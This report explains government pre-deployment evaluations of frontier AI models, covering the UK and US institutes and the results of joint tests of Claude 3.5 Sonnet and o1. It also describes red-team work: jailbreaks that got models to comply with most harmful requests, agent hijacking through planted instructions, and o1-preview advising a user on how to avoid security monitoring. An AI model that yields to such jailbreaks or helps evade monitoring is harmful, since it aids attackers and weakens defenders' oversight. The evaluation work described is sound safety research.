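# Risk Domains in Published Government Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

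## What government pre-deployment evaluations are and who publishes them

A government pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a state body runs on a frontier AI model before the developer releases it. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish most of the results. CAISI is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, and was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025. Both bodies also test models that are already on the market, and most of CAISI's published reports come from these post-release evaluations.

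An evaluation covers one or more risk domains, meaning areas of possible harm such as biological misuse or cyberattack. Each institute chooses its own domains, and these differ between the two countries and have shifted over time. The institutes' stated missions are the most obvious explanation, but the choices may also reflect how long testers had the model, what they were free to publish, and events at the time.

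### From agreement to report

Evaluators need access to models, which depends largely on developers' consent. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

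Access that depends on goodwill can lapse for reasons unrelated to the tests. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI got its access back after 17 days.

Testers have little time with a model before its launch. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post, sets out how the institute planned to use that time. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. If the results suggest a real jump in a worrying capability, testers spend another week or two on manual work, such as tailored prompts and new lines of attack. Serious findings at that stage justify several weeks of intensive probing by experts. UK AISI called this scheme a pilot and an ideal. A model that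 arrives shortly before launch may therefore get little beyond the automated tests, and UK AISI warned against making strong claims based on those tests alone.

The tests take several forms. In the simplest, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote. In agent tests, the model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. The most expensive form is the uplift study, which compares the performance of people who have the model with that of people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The difference is the uplift. These studies also show which scores on the cheaper tests should cause concern.

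Testers try to bring out the most a model can do by rewording prompts, adding software tools, giving the model extra training or finding ways around its restrictions. In 2024, UK AISI judged that it was still far from being able to claim it had come near the limit of a model's abilities. A low score therefore partly reflects the testers' effort.

The results go privately to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before or after launch. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic, including new universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt that gets a model to answer many requests it should refuse.

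Publishing a report is an optional last step in an evaluation. According to Beaumont, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but governments have published reports on far fewer. Some findings are made public only in the system card, the developer's own account of a model's tests and safeguards. A published report also doesn't certify that a model is safe, as UK AISI considered the science too young for that.

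### What the tests measure

Four quite different measurements can appear under the heading of an evaluation, sometimes in the same document.

Tests of dangerous capability examine what a model could help someone do, such as break into a network or produce a biological weapon. They also cover autonomy, the ability to do long tasks without human help. Evaluators often run these tests with some safeguards switched off to learn what a determined attacker could do with the model after getting past them.

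Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and testers measure their strength by attacking them. Testers also run a related test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email to make an agent that reads them act for the attacker. Safeguard results mean less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they look in testing.

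CAISI's censorship test measures political slant, specifically how often a model's answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. This is separate from other risks, since a model could do badly on the test and be harmless in every other respect.

Commercial or national competitiveness covers performance on ordinary tasks, price and adoption, usually in comparison with rivals. For example, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed leading US models by about eight months. This finding describes competitive position rather than a harm.

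A model may have alarming capabilities but strong safeguards, or weak safeguards but few capabilities that an attacker would want. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. Reading its results as a single verdict on risk would be a mistake, because poor performance also makes a model less useful to attackers.

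### The UK institute

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quotes its original aim of exploring all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. By October 2024 the institute said its mission was to "equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems".

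On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle announced the change in Munich, where he said that the staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding what counts as bias (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

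Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and told the UK Parliament that the new name matched the priorities the team had always had. One critic, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through its own institute.

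The change is a real cut from the aims of 2023, but it looks much smaller when compared with the testing program. The priorities that UK AISI published in October 2024, four months before the renaming, were misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, and did not include bias or free speech. Under societal impacts, the institute listed topics such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs. It continued that work after the renaming, publishing studies of chatbots and voters in September 2025 and of AI persuasion that December. The institute's stated purpose also barely changed. *Our Research Agenda*, published by UK AISI in May 2025, still describes the institute's job as equipping governments with an understanding of advanced AI, though it now specifies a "scientific" understanding and refers to "risks" where the earlier text had "safety".

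### The US institute

US AISI was part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Under the Biden administration, its job was to understand and define the risks of AI systems and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In April 2024 it agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, and the two institutes published joint reports on two models later that year.

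On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that US AISI would become CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the center six tasks:

- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
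- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- assess the capabilities of US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
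- coordinate evaluations with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence community;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged CAISI's primary role to be more or less the same as before. That is true of its work on standards, voluntary agreements and testing models for dangers, but less true of its tasks on foreign systems. Those tasks require CAISI to compare countries and look for foreign influence, which gives it reason to publish on price, market share and political slant. The administration's AI Action Plan gave it further reason by directing it to evaluate Chinese models.

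By March 2026, the competitive part of CAISI's mission was prominent. A NIST presentation that month listed CAISI's focus areas as the spread of AI through the US economy, an international environment that favors US AI, strategic competition with China, the secure deployment of US AI, and its protection from adversaries (NIST, 2026). The list does not include biological or chemical weapons, but a slide is weak evidence of an office's daily work, and CAISI's formal tasks still include both.

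On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in federal usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that agencies must make the switch in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but that the underlying legal definition stays the same for now. CAISI therefore changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), for reasons that had little to do with evaluation. The six tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are those of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits. Most of the center's model reports predate the order, so CAISI remains the more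 useful name for their publisher.

### The published reports

The table lists the main reports on specific models that the two institutes had published by early December 2026. It draws mostly on the publication lists of UK AISI and NIST. A dash means the list entry gives no test date.

| Published | Model and developer | Evaluator | Tests relative to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (Anthropic) | UK AISI and US AISI | Before |
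| December 18, 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | UK AISI and US AISI | Before |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | CAISI | After |
| November 26, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | Before, for Opus 4.5; — for the others |
| Tested November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | CAISI | After (released November 6, 2025) |
| Late March or April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | UK AISI | — |
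| Late April or early May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AISI | — |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | After |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | After |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | After (released June 16, 2026) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | UK AISI and CAISI | — |
| After August 14, 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | CAISI | After (released August 14, 2026) |
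| September 28, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | UK AISI | — |
| October 23, 2026 | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | UK AISI | —; follows an incident of July 2026 |

"Pre-deployment" refers to when the model is tested, so a report on the tests may come out after the model does. Testing before release can still lead the developer to change or delay the product, but after release it can only inform the people who use the model or have to defend against it. Testers may have to wait until release if the model is open-weight and its developer has no agreement with them.

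Since US AISI became CAISI, only Chinese models have been the main subjects of US reports. UK AISI published all of the table's post-2024 evaluations of American models on its own.

Some UK AISI publications do not fit this kind of table because they combine results from many models. The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 draws on two years of tests. Another study, from early 2026, tested seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model attempts an entire attack. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, is based on pre-deployment tests.

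### Other countries and the international network

No other government body, including the EU's AI Office and those in South Korea and Singapore, appears to have published a pre-deployment report on a named frontier model. Japan has come closest. On October 30, 2026, its AI Safety Institute published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai had already released GLM-5.3's weights, so this was a post-release evaluation.

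The institutes also work together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco, and its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The network runs joint tests to improve evaluation methods, not to judge whether a particular model is ready for release. In the exercise that UK AISI reported in July 2025, members worked on methods for testing agents by checking them for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

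## Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024: four risk domains

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024. On November 19, US AISI and UK AISI published a technical report on the tests they had run before the release. It covers four risk domains: biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of a model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

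The two institutes published a joint report, but each ran its own tests, often using quite different tasks to probe the same capability. They worked together on methods and interpretation, and both shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the launch.

### Why these domains

The four priorities that UK AISI published in October 2024 already appear in its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), a policy document from that February. Under misuse, the document focuses on chemical, biological and cyber risks. The institute chose areas where it judged the risks to be both significant and plausible, and where it or its partners had experts. In October, it added that it also looked for the greatest potential for harm, subjects such as national security where a government has knowledge that others lack, and work that nobody else was already doing.

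The White House (2024) gave the American reasons in a national security memorandum issued on October 24, two days after the model's release. The memorandum gave US AISI 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. The tests had to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

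The institutes had finished testing Claude by then, so the memorandum can't have determined their choice of domains. But the two lists are similar enough to suggest that US officials already agreed on what to look for. The main difference is chemistry, which the report covers only through a few of the harmful requests in its safeguard tests.

### Methods common to the tests

The institutes had access to the model for a limited period. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a separate set of tasks, checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance, and fixed those faults before running the full set.

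Many of the tests ran the model as an agent in a simple loop. The testing software sent the model a task description, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command, which the software ran in an isolated virtual environment. The software then added the output to the record and repeated the loop until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

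For comparison, the institutes ran some or all of the tests on three reference models: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Two of these had been on the market for months, which helps in judging how much a new model adds to existing risks. The institutes tuned their agents mainly to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made the institutes less likely to miss a real jump in the new model's abilities, but the tuning may also account for a small lead over an OpenAI model.

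The report gives uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores on individual tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard error mostly shows how much a result might have changed with a different selection of tasks. Some tests had so few tasks that their standard errors are large.

### Biological capabilities

The concern in biology was that a model able to assist with ordinary research could also help someone produce and use a dangerous pathogen. US AISI assessed this indirectly with LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks that includes scores from PhD-level experts. Models already did about as well as experts on many textbook-style tests, so a slightly higher score on one of those would have revealed little.

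US AISI used five of the benchmark's eight question sets, totaling 1,166 questions. They cover DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables from research papers (244), figures from papers (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning (33). The human experts had used software for the sequence and cloning questions, so for those sets US AISI gave the models a programming tool with standard bioinformatics packages.

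With the tool, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and much worse on protocols, figures and cloning. The tool made a large difference to the sequence score but no clear difference to the cloning score. US AISI published these results as bar charts with error bars, without exact percentages. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports in its summary of findings that the model performed about as well as the reference models overall.

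The human experts could skip questions, but US AISI required the models to answer every one. To make the scores comparable, it gave the experts credit for each skipped question equal to the chance of guessing correctly. It also ran a version in which the models could skip questions but had no tools. In that version, the models generally answered fewer questions than the experts and got a smaller share of their answers right.

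US AISI acknowledged that these multiple-choice results show little about biological risk. A model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the other options, and the questions cover legitimate research but not knowledge of biological weapons. The institute suggested that uplift studies in a real laboratory would give a better idea of the model's effect.

UK AISI also assessed the model's biological abilities, but the report states only that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The most likely reason is UK AISI's February 2024 policy, which keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests and restricts the publication of information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. US AISI did not face this problem with LAB-Bench because anyone can download that benchmark.

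Still, UK AISI did not keep every biology score secret. The same policy document reports that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. But that was a general trend, and results for a named company's newest model are more sensitive. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, the public can't tell whether the British results were more worrying than the American ones.

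### Cyber capabilities

In the cyber domain, US AISI and UK AISI were mainly concerned that a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities automatically. The same skills help developers find and fix flaws, and the institutes did not try to determine whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag challenges. Fifteen came from the public CSAW competition, and in-house and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it demands. The lowest level in use was "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security. The next levels were apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert. The scale continues up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but UK AISI had no tasks that hard, and most of its challenges were at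 the lowest two levels.

US AISI used Cybench, a public benchmark. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. It measures difficulty by "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. It uses only recent competitions to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training.

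Both institutes gave each model ten attempts at each challenge. Pass@10 counts a challenge as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't. The table gives Pass@10 for the British challenges and the average success rate of single attempts, with standard errors, for Cybench. A dash means the institutes published no score.

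| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Older Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 29 non-expert challenges | 90% | 82% | — | 52% |
| UK AISI, 14 apprentice challenges | 36% | 29% | — | 0% |
| US AISI, Cybench (40 challenges) | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 19.0% ± 5.4 |

The upgrade made little difference to cyber performance. The summary highlights a rise from 29% to 36% on apprentice-level challenges, but there were only 14 challenges, so the upgraded model solved five instead of four. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on five out of 14 is about 13 percentage points, nearly twice the gap. On Cybench, the upgraded model's Pass@10 score was 32.5%, one challenge below the best reference model's 35%. UK AISI found a clearer improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities at the non-expert level, where the success rate rose from 59% to 82% on 17 challenges.

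All four models did much better on challenges that humans had solved quickly. None of them solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. When Zhang and colleagues tested models a few months earlier, none could solve a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes without step-by-step guidance. Their models included the older Sonnet and o1-preview, both of which solved a 75-minute challenge at least once in US AISI's tests. US AISI had built a different agent, fixed bugs in some of the challenges and allowed ten attempts. These changes in testing probably explain more of the higher limit than differences between the models do.

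UK AISI also had experts work with the model on three of the harder challenges to find out how much human help it needed. The experts gave it hints or corrected its course when it got stuck. The model was better at diagnosis than at execution. In one challenge, it found two of the three vulnerabilities but could not exploit the crucial one, even with more hints. In another, the experts supplied the right strategy and the outline of a program, but the model still could not write working code.

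UK AISI did not test three of the nine areas of cyber skill it had identified: social engineering, malicious code, and knowledge of the systems behind critical national infrastructure. It also could not draw firm conclusions about the model's ability to plan and carry out longer attacks. The model did slightly worse on private challenges than on public ones, which might mean it had seen some public solutions in training, but the numbers were too small to be sure.

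These scores are now out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026, Claude models could solve all of RAND's own capture-the-flag challenges in under an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, and the company no longer considers the benchmark informative, according to *Section 3*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. The newest models have also outgrown UK AISI's cyber tests, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that AI models now take only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years.

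### Software and AI development

US AISI and UK AISI gave two reasons for including programming as a risk domain. First, measuring how far AI can automate AI development helps governments track the pace of progress and the risks that come with it. Second, a model that is fairly harmless itself might help someone build a dangerous one. The institutes gave the example of a model that can't assist with cyberattacks but can help develop another that does.

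US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of 13 machine learning challenges. In a typical challenge, the agent gets a working program, such as one that identifies marine wildlife in undersea photographs, and has to improve its accuracy or speed. US AISI dropped four challenges that came with little or no starting code and gave each model five attempts at each of the remaining nine. It scored the results on a scale from 0%, for the starting program or a simple baseline, to 100%, usually for the best human entry on a public leaderboard. A score of 50% means the agent closed half the gap between the two.

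UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning. It adapted just over half of the groups from METR, a nonprofit that studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks. Each task would take a human expert between 5 minutes and 20 hours. The simplest general reasoning tasks involve looking up information and interpreting data, while the software tasks include repairing faulty servers. Neither institute published scores for o1-preview in this domain.

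| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Older Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, MLAgentBench | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 22.5% ± 6.3 |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| UK AISI, machine learning | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 29% | 35% |

US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet on MLAgentBench, despite the new model's seemingly substantial lead. (The institutes' summary gives the older model's score as 48%, while the detailed results give 46.2%.) The new model's performance was also uneven, and on a challenge to make a language model run faster, it scored about 10%, compared with 47% for the older version.

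The 5% score for machine learning deserves more attention than it got. Of UK AISI's three categories, this is the closest to the harm the institutes were concerned about, yet their summary gives only the scores for the other two. The score comes from only two tasks. The model repaired a faulty training run in 10% of its attempts. It never wrote an efficient enough program for removing duplicates from a large dataset, a task that takes an expert about six hours. UK AISI staff who reviewed its work on the second task found that it tended to choose a plausible solution without experimenting first, and did not test its programs on a sample of the data.

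UK AISI also reported that some tasks did not get the planned number of attempts and that staff may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

In February 2024, UK AISI's description of autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself online, persuade or deceive people, and create models more capable than itself. The published tests are relevant only to the last of these. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* is similarly limited, using software engineering tasks as an early indicator of autonomous abilities that might become risky.

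### Safeguards

UK AISI tested the model's safeguards with three sets of malicious requests. HarmBench is a public collection that covers many kinds of harm. AgentHarm, which UK AISI developed with the company Gray Swan AI, consists of malicious tasks for an agent to carry out with simulated tools. The third is a private set of questions about crime that UK AISI wrote in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It used 46 of these questions, covering violence and self-harm, fraud and identity theft, and illegal sales. UK AISI was therefore testing for ordinary crime some months before it had a criminal misuse team.

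UK AISI developed its main jailbreak against the older Sonnet, using a publicly known technique, and did not adapt the prompt to the new model. In a single attempt, the jailbreak got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests and 71.8% of the questions about crime. With five attempts, the figures rose to 97.8% and 85.3%. The older model had complied more than 97% of the time on the first attempt. The upgraded model's lower first-attempt rates don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, since a jailbreak tends to work best on the model it was made for.

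Some jailbreaks make a model less competent, which would limit their value to an attacker. To check for this, UK AISI applied its jailbreak to GPQA, a benchmark of harmless but difficult science questions. The model's accuracy barely changed, falling from 60.6% to 60.1%. When the model acted as an agent, a basic attack template raised the share of AgentHarm tasks it went along with from 12.9% to 84.4%. One public jailbreak was less effective, succeeding on 19% of requests within 20 attempts, down from 53% against the older model.

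US AISI tried four jailbreaks on HarmBench requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. A language model graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1, but with each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The grader gave exactly the same score as US AISI staff on 32 of 50 sample answers. It was a non-public version of the upgraded Sonnet that does not refuse requests, so the institute had more access than Anthropic's customers did.

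The American and British findings agree, but they are not fully independent, because one of the four American jailbreaks was UK AISI's main jailbreak and another was a public attack that UK AISI had modified. Even so, this is the best-supported result in the report, because the differences are far larger than any plausible error and appear across several datasets and attack methods. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and both institutes noted that the same was true of other public models.

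The tests did not cover measures outside the model that can prevent misuse. The institutes also did not try to decide which requests a model should refuse, a question on which companies and countries differ.

### Were the results alarming?

The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, found the combination of biology and safeguard results alarming. It argued that the model, with the right tools, could match or outdo human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which could help someone engineer a harmful pathogen. Public jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. The group wrote that a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall in any other industry. It added that other companies' models might be worse, since Anthropic had a better reputation for safety than most of its competitors. The group wanted Congress to formally authorize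 US AISI and empower it to continue its work.

The argument is right about safeguards, and the institutes' caveats strengthen it. Their staff had little time, mostly reused old attacks, and expected the public to find better ones after the release.

The claim about biology is much weaker. The model beat the experts on one of five question sets, by a small margin, in a multiple-choice test of legitimate research skills. It did much worse than the experts on protocols and cloning, which are closer to practical laboratory work. US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons or measure whether the model helped anyone in a real laboratory.

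The group's alarm depends on the model having dangerous knowledge and a jailbreak giving users access to it, and the published tests don't establish that combination. The LAB-Bench questions are harmless, so the model answers them without a jailbreak. The HarmBench results show that a jailbroken model will respond to requests about chemical and biological weapons, and US AISI's grader rated many of those responses as detailed and helpful. But the grader was a language model with a rubric rather than a biologist checking whether the instructions would work. The GPQA result suggests that a jailbreak leaves the model's scientific ability intact, so the concern would be serious for a model that already had dangerous knowledge.

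The comparison with a product recall is flawed because US AISI and UK AISI set no standard for the model to fail. They also warned against treating their findings as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release. Anthropic applied its own threshold and judged that the model did not need the stricter protections it reserves for more dangerous systems. Anthropic was judging its own product, however, and UK AISI's unpublished biology results might support or contradict its conclusion. The public evidence shows that the model had weak safeguards, but does not prove that it could help with biological weapons.

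### What the report leaves out

The four domains do not include political bias, persuasion or privacy, though neither institute had ruled these subjects out. UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* lists "impacts on society" among the targets of the institute's evaluations. In a social bias experiment that the institute described in February 2024, a model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time to a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, but 13% of the time when the parents were less well off.

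The White House memorandum required tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and called for tests to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression "as appropriate". It left nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, which is why the report does not cover them.

Anthropic's own testing was broader, covering fourteen policy areas and six languages, with particular attention to subjects such as election integrity, child safety and hate. Anthropic also examined a new feature that lets the model operate a computer by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing. It advised users to take extra precautions with this feature because hidden instructions could mislead the model. The joint report includes no test of the feature or of agent hijacking.

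The narrow focus on security therefore predates the political changes of 2025 in both countries. Limited time may partly explain this focus, since a good test of persuasion needs human participants, and UK AISI had described such studies as slow and difficult to design.

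## OpenAI o1, December 2024: three risk domains

On December 5, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. On December 18, US AISI and UK AISI published a joint report on their pre-release tests of the model. It covers three risk domains: cyber capabilities, biological capabilities, and software and AI development. The Claude report a month earlier had also covered safeguards, which US AISI and UK AISI left out this time without giving a reason.

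The procedure was otherwise much the same. The institutes compared o1 with four models that were already public: o1-preview, GPT-4o, and the older and upgraded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The version tested

The institutes did not publish the dates of their tests. They tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public model. This version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, a serious handicap in agent tests. Staff adjusted the prompts and gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found that some faults remained, made more fixes and ran the full set again. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

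On December 17, the day before the report came out, OpenAI (2024) began offering developers an o1 with additional training and support for calling outside functions, and announced that ChatGPT would soon switch to it. OpenAI stated that the new version kept the frontier capabilities the company had measured in its own tests. Even so, the institutes' scores measure neither the o1 that ChatGPT users got on December 5 nor the one that developers got on December 17. They are best read as a minimum for what o1 could do.

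The table gives the main scores, with standard errors where the institutes published them. A dash means the report gives no overall figure in its text or tables.

| Test | o1 | Upgraded Sonnet | Older Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, Cybench, solved within ten attempts | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 32.5% ± 7.6 | 35.0% ± 7.6 | 27.5% ± 7.1 |
| US AISI, Cybench, average single attempt | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 | 26.2% ± 6.5 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 21.0% ± 5.8 |
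| UK AISI, non-expert cyber challenges | 79% | 90% | — | — | — |
| UK AISI, apprentice cyber challenges | 36% | 46% | — | — | — |
| US AISI, MLAgentBench, average attempt | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.6% ± 6.1 | 30.0% ± 7.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 | 23.6% ± 5.3 |
| US AISI, MLAgentBench, best of ten | 81.0% ± 3.8 | 72.5% ± 9.3 | 62.1% ± 8.8 | 78.3% ± 5.4 | 55.9% ± 9.8 |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 50% | 67% | — | — | — |
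| UK AISI, machine learning | 2% | 2% | — | — | — |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 57% | — | — | 58% | — |

### Cyber capabilities

US AISI again gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench. o1 solved 18, four more than the best reference models. It solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three that none of them did. All three were in cryptography, where the solver typically has to recover hidden data by exploiting a flaw in its encryption.

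NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the institutes' summary of the report, describes o1 as largely on par with the reference models across all three domains, apart from its stronger performance in cryptography. The institutes did not explain this difference. Long chains of mathematical reasoning help with cryptography, which may be part of the reason, though OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason in the same way and it solved none of the three cryptography challenges.

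o1's lead is probably real but small. It solved one of the three extra challenges on all ten attempts, another on three and the last on one. The standard errors of the overall scores overlap, but they mostly reflect the choice of challenges, and all the models faced the same ones. The results for o1 and the upgraded Sonnet differ on four challenges, all in o1's favor. If the two models were equally good, all four would favor o1 about one time in 16. US AISI also retested Sonnet for this report, and Sonnet solved one more challenge than in November, so repeating the whole test could easily change the margin.

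Like the models in the Claude report, o1 failed all 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. But it kept solving challenges late in its 100-message allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress, so a larger allowance might have raised its score.

The British tests ranked the models differently. On UK AISI's 47 challenges, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Sonnet at both the non-expert and apprentice levels, though UK AISI judged the differences to be within the margin of error. The apprentice-level gap is probably a single challenge, since o1's 36% matches five out of 14 and Sonnet's 46% matches six out of 13. (The technical report's own summary gives o1 46%, but its detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.) Fifteen of the 40 Cybench challenges are in cryptography, whereas UK AISI's list of nine cyber skills doesn't include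 it as a separate entry.

In additional tests, UK AISI also found that o1-preview could warn a user that a technique might set off security monitoring, and advise on how to avoid that. The scores don't capture this ability. UK AISI expected o1 to have a similar one.

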